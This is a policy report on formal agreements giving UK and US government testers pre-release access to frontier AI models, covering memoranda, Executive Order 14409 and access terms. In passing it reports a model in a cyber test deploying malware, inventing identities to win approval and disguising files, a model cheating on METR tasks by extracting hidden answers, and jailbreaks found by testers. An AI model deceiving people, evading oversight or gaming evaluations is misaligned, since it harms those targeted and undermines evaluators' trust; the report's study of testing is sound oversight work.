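# Formal access agreements for government testing of frontier AI models before release

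## What government testing before release is, and why developers must consent

In pre-release testing, outsiders evaluate a frontier AI model before its developer, the company that built it, makes it available to customers or the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Recent examples are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Until release, the developer decides who may use the model.

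The British government does some of this testing through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government does some through a small centre in the Commerce Department. Neither body can stop a launch or require a developer to hand over a model, so they can test only if the developer agrees. The testing therefore depends on the quality of the agreement and on the people who keep it going. The main practical question for anyone drafting such an agreement is whether written rules can keep the testing going after those people leave.

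### What the evaluators look for

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the priorities of the AI Security Institute (AISI) as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. On its website, AISI also lists the loss of human control, which covers whether a model could do AI research by itself, copy itself, or evade human oversight.

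In cyber tests, evaluators build a mock company network, let a model attack it and record how far it gets. One such attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, The Star reported, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. In biology and chemistry, evaluators test how much a model knows and whether it helps a novice with lab work. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, summarised two years of results. It said models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with lab work that had been beyond them.

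Loss of control is harder to test for, because evaluators are watching for something nobody asked the model to do. It occurred during a cyber test in the summer of 2026. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers halted the exercise after about an hour. The AI Security Institute disclosed that the agents had aimed these actions at real people and organisations.

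Much of this work requires testing a model without the full safeguards developers put around it, meaning trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a nerve agent, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have helped. Developers therefore often supply a reduced-safeguard model, with some or all of these protections removed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the US centre, confirmed in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* that companies do so "frequently". Evaluators need to know the model's underlying capability because safeguards can fail. By the end of 2025, AISI's testers had found a way around the protections of every system they tried, although the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting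 past a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

### Why before release, and why only with consent

Test findings are most useful while the developer still controls every copy of the model, because it can still strengthen the refusals, add filters, restrict the first customers or postpone the launch. AISI passes its results to developers so that they can make such changes. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the aim to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as finding vulnerabilities to "fix them before they are widely used". If testers find the same problem after release, the company already has paying customers, and anyone inclined to misuse the model has had it for as long as the testers have. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone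 can download and run it, and those copies cannot be recalled if a later test finds a problem.

A government also cannot do early testing on its own initiative. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasted AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A government can get a car to crash-test, and it can get some AI models too. In 2026 AISI tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without needing anyone's permission, because both have downloadable weights. It found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. But an unreleased closed model is held on its developer's computers and cannot be bought or downloaded. Even after launch, the reduced-safeguard version stays with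 the developer. So a testing body without legal powers needs the company's help at every step, from the first login onwards.

### The two testing bodies

AISI grew quickly. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he came to Whitehall in June 2023. The government launched the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, called it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with £240 million granted in 2025 and about £66 million to spend each year. It received a further £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor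 unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then, a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* had moved responsibility for the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government.

The American body has had less money and less stability. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, following President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a July 2026 report on a House hearing, put the centre's fiscal 2026 budget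 at $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. At that hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it is hard to recruit testing experts who can easily earn more in industry. A bill then before Congress would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thought it needed closer to $100 million. The Associated Press found that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

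Neither body's funding gives it authority over a launch. AISI says it "is not a regulator". It does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, identified the "absence of powers of compulsion" as a possible obstacle to getting models at all. In the US, NIST presents the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements". An evaluator in either country who finds something alarming can tell the developer and ministers or officials, but the developer still decides what to do about it.

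Emran Mian, a senior official in the British science department, told MPs that government testers are needed because companies have a commercial interest in "the rush to market", and relying on them alone would mean "companies marking their own homework". But government testers can examine a model before release only if the company chooses to give them access.

### From Bletchley to the first US agreements

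The arrangement dates from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies endorsed a short text, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reproduces in full. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of coming together "to collaborate on testing the next generation" of models, and acknowledged that developers and governments should assess the risks before and after deployment.

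The text commits nobody to very much, and no company promises in it to give anyone a model, by any date or in any form. Governments recognise a growing role in ensuring that models "developed within their countries" are externally evaluated. Eight of the ten companies were American, so on a strict reading their models were primarily the US government's responsibility. A saving clause preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever the models are used, but Britain's claim to test American models had little other support in the text.

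British politicians described a firmer commitment. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that developers had agreed to do pre-deployment testing with governments "for the most extreme risks". Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, went furthest, saying in the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traced a promise of pre-release access by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to voluntary commitments that the government had secured before the summit. These four informed accounts differ on who promised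 what, which makes it hard to hold anyone to a promise.

In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Anthropic had by then launched Claude 3, at the time the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI a window to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". AISI gave a more positive account in May, writing that it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since one completed test and several unfinished conversations would fit both.

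The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee could not confirm the reports, but its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the access problem, "if accurate, a major concern". The committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether developers had made changes as a result or had declined to. It also wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. The request about changes was more important, because the answer would show whether testing had altered a launch. Naming developers that refused would have been difficult to justify under the Bletchley text, because a company could withhold a model without breaking a written promise.

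A new government replied in January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers said they would legislate to give AISI a statutory basis, though the aim was to strengthen its lead in "voluntary collaboration". They also said that work on access agreements with developers was continuing. Fourteen months after Bletchley, then, Britain was still negotiating some of the access its politicians had announced.

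The American centre had meanwhile put its access in writing. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of intent, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. This is more definite than Bletchley, since it identifies who gives access, who receives it and roughly when. That November the British and American institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both companies had been on Politico's list in the spring. The memoranda may have led to this testing, or the companies may just have needed time to work out how to provide access.

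### One model at a time

Testing has since become routine. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and on that day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK total is a count of models, while the US total is a count of evaluations. Both include testing done after release, and neither total shows what share of frontier models a government tested before launch.

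Google DeepMind, the only company that Politico had credited with giving access in 2024, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving AISI the model. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that *TIME* established this only that August, when the lawmakers protested. A company spokesperson said that it had shared the model with the institute, but did not show that it had done so before launch. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only about a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

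Access to one model gives a testing body no right to test the next. For each launch, the developer decides again whether to let evaluators in, which version to give them and how many days they get, and the government has to ask in time. By October 2026, AISI again had access to the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan announced this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was confident that the testing would go ahead, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

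## Choosing the form of agreement and knowing what it binds

How long a government can count on access depends partly on what the two sides have signed. They can work informally, sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU), sign a binding contract, or use a government framework that companies can join. Nearly all publicly available access agreements are MoUs, which their signatories deliberately made unenforceable in court.

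### Four forms of agreement

In an informal arrangement, a company's safety team and a government's testers agree by email or in a meeting, without signing anything, that the testers may use a model for some days before launch. If the company changes its mind, nobody can point to a promise it has broken, and the arrangement ends when one side stops replying. But people who trust each other can set it up or change it within a day, which is useful when a launch date moves. Google DeepMind and AISI may have worked like this for some time. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had partnered with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The company's memorandum with the British government came two years later. Private paperwork may have supported the earlier testing, but none is public.

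A memorandum of understanding is signed by people senior enough to be embarrassed if the arrangement fails. In Britain, a cabinet minister has signed one with the company's chief executive. Courts generally look at what the parties intended, not at the document's title, so parties who want no legal effect add a sentence saying so. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, is "not intended to have legal effect". It also allows the signatories to make separate arrangements for specific areas of work, so a more detailed agreement can sit under it. On its own, a memorandum gives a disappointed party grounds to complain publicly but not to sue. Either side can withdraw, and changing the text takes as long as the senior signatories need to agree on new wording.

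A contract is the only one of the four forms that a court would enforce against both sides. People with authority to commit each organisation must sign it. It ends on the terms they wrote into it, and changing it requires an amendment that both sides accept, which usually involves lawyers. A contract does not necessarily guarantee access. A confidentiality contract typically obliges the testers to protect what the company shows them, but does not oblige the company to show them anything. A research contract could oblige the developer to supply a model, but a lawsuit would still be a poor remedy if the developer failed to do so. The testing window, meaning the days between evaluators getting working access and the model's release, is shorter than almost any court case, and a government's loss from not testing is hard to value in money. A binding access clause would probably be more useful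 inside the company, because staff planning a launch have to take a contractual date seriously.

Under an executive framework, a president orders agencies to set up a process, and companies decide whether to use it. The agencies have to follow the order, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The framework also lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, President Biden signed his order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later.

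| Form | Who signs | If a party breaks it | How it ends | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal arrangement | Nobody | Loss of goodwill | One side stops cooperating | Within a day |
| Non-binding MoU | In Britain, a minister and a chief executive | Public embarrassment, but no claim in court | On its end date, if it has one, or when either side walks away | As soon as the signatories agree on new wording |
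| Binding contract | People authorised to commit each side | Damages or a court order | On the terms in the contract | Only by an amendment that both sides accept |
| Executive framework | The president; companies then opt in | No legal penalty for a company, though it may lose favour | The president, or a later one, revokes it | By a new order, or when agencies revise the details |

An executive framework carries the most political authority, but it binds a developer less than an ordinary contract. Drafters will usually do best to combine forms. The political commitment fits in a short public memorandum, while duties that either side might want to enforce, especially secrecy, belong in a contract. Dates and model versions change with every launch, so they are better kept in a schedule that officials can amend without a minister's approval.

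### Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific of Britain's published texts. It is dated 11 December and signed by Liz Kendall, then science secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Most of it is not about testing. The first section covers public services, including a possible "Gemini for Government" and a version of Gemini built around England's national curriculum. The second covers science and gives British researchers priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. In the introduction, Google DeepMind also supports the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal. Under that deal, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the UK, the two governments plan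 to exchange staff between their testing institutes and work towards best practice in measuring AI models.

AISI appears only in the third section. Google DeepMind will deepen its work with the institute through "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The two will also do joint research on safety, security and societal resilience, with the company giving AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". That phrase is the closest thing to a promise of access in the three British memoranda.

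The memorandum's wording on access is still a long way from a promise of pre-release testing. The parties did not say over whom AISI has priority, which might be the public, paying customers or other outside testers. The section on science also gives British scientists "priority access", with no evident connection to release dates. "Technical" access could mean an ordinary login or something much deeper, and "frontier models" could include models already on sale. The phrase is also attached to a sentence about joint research, and the words "testing", "evaluation" and "before release" appear nowhere in the memorandum. Google DeepMind could hand over a model on launch day and arguably keep to the wording. The omission of pre-release testing is strange, since lawmakers had protested only four months earlier that AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch.

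The company's account supports the narrower reading. Isaac and Larter describe the memorandum as broadening an existing partnership "from testing" to research. They offer access to models, data and ideas "to accelerate research progress" on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI's effect on people's wellbeing, and simulated economic tasks. On this account, pre-release testing was already happening and would continue alongside the memorandum, so any terms governing the testing are in another document or unwritten.

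The general terms come last. The parties are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. AISI is not a party, so when responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, the memorandum still named the science secretary. The move probably changed little in principle because the minister acted for the Crown, but Google could not learn from the text whom to contact afterwards.

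The memorandum took effect on the last signature and "will remain active for 36 months", so it should run until about December 2028. That is long enough to cover many model launches, and the fixed term gives officials a date by which to renegotiate. Nobody is obliged to stay for the full three years, because the next clause makes the whole memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements". The last part of that clause lets the parties add a contract on access or secrecy without reopening the memorandum. It is not public whether they have done so.

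Under other clauses, taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in any competition for public contracts, and creates no financial commitments. The rule on contracts is ordinary good practice, but it also means that ministers cannot use them to reward early access or punish a refusal. The firmest language concerns personal data, which the parties "shall" handle in line with privacy law, though they are already legally required to do so.

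The parties left out details that an official would need to arrange a test. They set no notice period before a launch and no testing window. They named no office on either side to make or receive a request, and included no procedure for resolving disputes or leaving early. Suppose AISI learned on a Monday that Google planned to release a model on Thursday. Its staff could remind the company of their "priority", but they could not cite a set number of days or name a person at Google responsible for answering.

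### The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

Britain signed two earlier memoranda in 2025, and both contain less about access. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, the day before ministers renamed AISI. It mainly covers the use of AI in public services, supply chains and support for start-ups. On security, the science department and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what risks they bring, but Anthropic does not commit to supplying any model.

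The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, is looser still. OpenAI and the government will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, and joint safety research. Both this memorandum and Anthropic's are voluntary, not legally binding, and have no end date. Each also refers to an existing partnership with AISI without giving its terms. Those unpublished terms would be more useful than the memoranda for judging Britain's access.

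Of the three companies' memoranda, Google DeepMind's has the firmest wording on access and OpenAI's the weakest, but access in September 2026 did not closely follow that ranking. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before release, although its memorandum lists little more than possibilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI that month without breaching its memorandum. AISI also had Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, which is consistent with Google's memorandum, but it had tested Google's models before the memorandum existed. These few launches cannot prove that wording makes no difference, but they suggest that companies were deciding on other grounds. A government that wants to rely on the text will need firmer terms than these memoranda contain.

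### What is public about the American agreements

The American agreements are more clearly about testing, but the public knows them only through announcements. When NIST announced the August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said the centre planned to work closely with its British counterpart and send both companies suggestions for safety improvements. It linked the evaluations to President Biden's 2023 order on AI and to companies' voluntary commitments to his administration.

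President Trump rescinded that order within five months of the signing, but the partnerships continued. The centre later renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The two companies' agreements are therefore still memoranda. The American experience also shows that a new government can rewrite a memorandum to suit its priorities without having to abandon it, which is a strength of the form.

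Anthropic's agreement had to withstand a dispute with the Pentagon as well as a change of president. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were unresolved when the updated memorandum became public. A testing agreement with a technical agency can evidently continue while another part of the government is in open conflict with the company. The centre had little protection, since it still lacked a permanent legal basis.

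The centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, further assessment after it, and research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also let evaluators work with models in classified settings, and the parties kept the terms flexible so that they could react quickly as AI advances. Flexible drafting is sensible when models change every few months, but it can also mean the parties left the dates and versions open. NIST does not call these agreements memoranda or give their legal form.

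When a company signs with the centre, evaluators from across government may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. The centre's page, which NIST maintains, lists evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence community among the centre's tasks. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers would want to know whether their agreements let the centre share test results with that office, and the public has no way to check.

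NIST announced the five agreements without publishing their text, which does not appear to have been released elsewhere either. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. The May agreements brought in more developers, but Meta was not among the companies the centre named.

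NIST does use more formal research agreements. On 27 March 2026 the centre signed a CRADA, a type of research contract that US law provides for federal laboratories and outside partners, with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working on data without exposing it. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test must stay confidential. The centre therefore knows how to make this kind of agreement, and the project addresses confidentiality, a problem every developer raises. But OpenMined does not build frontier models, and nothing public shows a similar contract with a company that does.

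The public does not know how many days of testing the developers accepted, whether they must give notice of a launch, or which versions of a model they must supply. It is also not public how either side can leave, whether separate confidentiality contracts exist, or what the renegotiation changed. NIST says that companies "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard models, but this does not establish that they have to. The American announcements sound more definite than the British ones, but the agreements themselves may not be more precise.

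### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House had withdrawn an earlier version. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI* describes weeks of internal deliberation, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to concerns about American competitiveness. In a dispute over the timeline, industry representatives had argued that a longer one would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days.

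The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were in charge. They only had to consult NIST, although a month earlier NIST had presented its own centre as industry's main point of contact for testing.

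The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also set a threshold, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". Coverage depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order therefore cannot replace the broader testing that the centre does under its own agreements.

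The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model will be covered while they are still developing it.

If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, these days run back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually counted them back from public release. The partners are organisations that receive a model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and utilities. If a developer planned to give a model to these partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from about the end of January, two months before the public. The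 order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered only three days would also comply.

Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, but it requires the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. That list includes much of what companies fear when they hand over an unreleased model.

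Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore cannot use the order to delay a launch until testing is complete. But this limit applies only to that section and does not affect other legal powers. That same June, the administration placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) recounts both events. Developers will take what happened to those models into account when considering whether to decline a voluntary review.

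The order also creates no right that developers or anyone else can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. If an evaluator leaked a model's details, the developer could not sue for breach of the order and would have to rely on other law or on a contract. Even a developer that fully intends to take part therefore has good reason to want a separate confidentiality agreement.

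Refusing carries no formal penalty, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, warns that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early help with cybersecurity or become a trusted partner. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind has the opposite rule on contracts. The American approach gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate, but makes their cooperation less voluntary.

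The Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also noted that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Better drafting alone would not fix these problems. A longer review would find more, for example, but industry had already objected to one.

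### Objections to the NSA's double role

The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold for covered models and says the director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model is covered, or both. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as both, and objects that one official sets the standard and then judges who meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

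Liu proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards. These centres already work with the agencies involved, have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from the developers they would judge. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

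The objection is serious because errors in either direction would be hard to detect. A model that the benchmark underrates would miss the review, and a company whose model is overrated would lose up to a month for no reason. Developers could catch some errors, since the order allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate", but they have an obvious interest in how their own models score. Liu accepts that outside assessors would add time and cost. They would cause less delay if they checked the benchmark in advance and did not have to examine every model during its 30 days.

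A commentary in The Next Web goes further and calls the combination of secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism". This overstates the legal position, because a company can refuse and launch anyway. The phrase is more accurate in practice, given the export controls and the possible loss of contracts. A company that disagreed with its designation would also have trouble disputing it publicly.

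### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was ready by its deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. An official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

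Officials met companies the next day. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Forlini's sources described the document as a current draft, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the official position that it was complete. Both could be right if the agencies had finished their version and were still discussing with companies how to apply it.

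Companies outside the process cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, and the secrecy is also awkward for allied governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to its questions. If AISI qualified, it could receive American models after the US government's review but before the public. Otherwise, it would have to keep relying on its own arrangements with each company.

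Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the most important technology in the world cannot have "secret, voluntary rules". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the leaked parts did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. The institute's criticism is plausible because the order is restricted to cyber capability, but it is hard to assess while the text is secret. There are legitimate reasons to keep test questions and thresholds from developers' rivals and hostile states, but they apply much less to a notice period or a confidentiality rule.

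Public reporting on the tests shrank around then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the White House had still not released the framework.

Companies gave the government access without waiting for the framework. The government had already worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini expected the framework to formalise dealings of this kind. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework gave the government anything it was not already getting.

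### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a board committee should oversee everything and make sure problems get fixed.

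As reported, no layer obliges a company to give the government a model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not accept a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method, and plan to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The auditor's task also differs from that of AISI or the US centre, since the auditor examines whether a company's controls work, which need not involve testing what an unreleased model can do.

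The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which makes it about as binding as a memorandum, though a president and six company leaders are watching whether the others comply. Signing it also doesn't reliably indicate which companies give the government access to their models. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the US centre but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed but have no announced agreement. A company could satisfy all four layers by using a private auditor, without ever giving government evaluators access to a model before launch.

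## Specifying the model, the information and the testing time

An agreement that officials can rely on has to state what the developer will supply, in measurable terms that both sides can check. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind promises "priority technical access", which the company could arguably provide by sending evaluators a login the night before launch. Evaluators would learn far more if it gave them a version without safeguards a month earlier, along with its own test results and an engineer to call when something breaks, but either arrangement would arguably satisfy the memorandum.

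Few such terms are public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors under custom contracts, which the public rarely sees. Developers also have a lot of influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

### What an agreement has to specify

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave an unusually itemised account of its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the finished model) and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards. METR used both through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its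 coding tool, Codex, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. An access agreement should also specify the number of testing days, a computing budget and an engineer to call, none of which are on METR's list.

The exact version matters because developers keep changing a model and its filters until launch. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber use, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the protections. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. An agreement can reduce the risk of leaving the final version unverified by identifying the checkpoint and filter settings and reserving a few days to retest any changes.

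A promise to "remove the safeguards" is also too vague, because developers use several. They train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with separate filters called classifiers, and ban accounts for suspicious activity. Evaluators need all of these switched off to measure what the model can do. When testing the safeguards themselves, they need them switched on, then off one at a time, to see which one stopped an attack. The agreement should therefore provide at least two versions of the model and a separate switch for each filter.

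The tools a model can use also affect test results. A model that can run commands may be able to break into a test network, while the same model in a chat window can only describe how. Evaluators need the tools that customers will have, working from the first day of testing.

Testers with good tools may still not get a clear result. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

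METR still reached a judgement because further benchmark scores from OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, persuaded it that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. A year earlier, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Listing the documents to be shared in an agreement can therefore help testers reach a judgement when scores are ambiguous.

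Evaluators also need engineers at the developer who can fix problems quickly. If a bug makes the model refuse harmless commands, the model will appear less capable than it is, and the developer may be the only one able to find the cause. A one-day wait for a reply uses a fifth of a five-day testing window.

### A taxonomy of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three dimensions that can be used to describe the terms of an access agreement: access to the model, information about it, and the evaluation timeframe.

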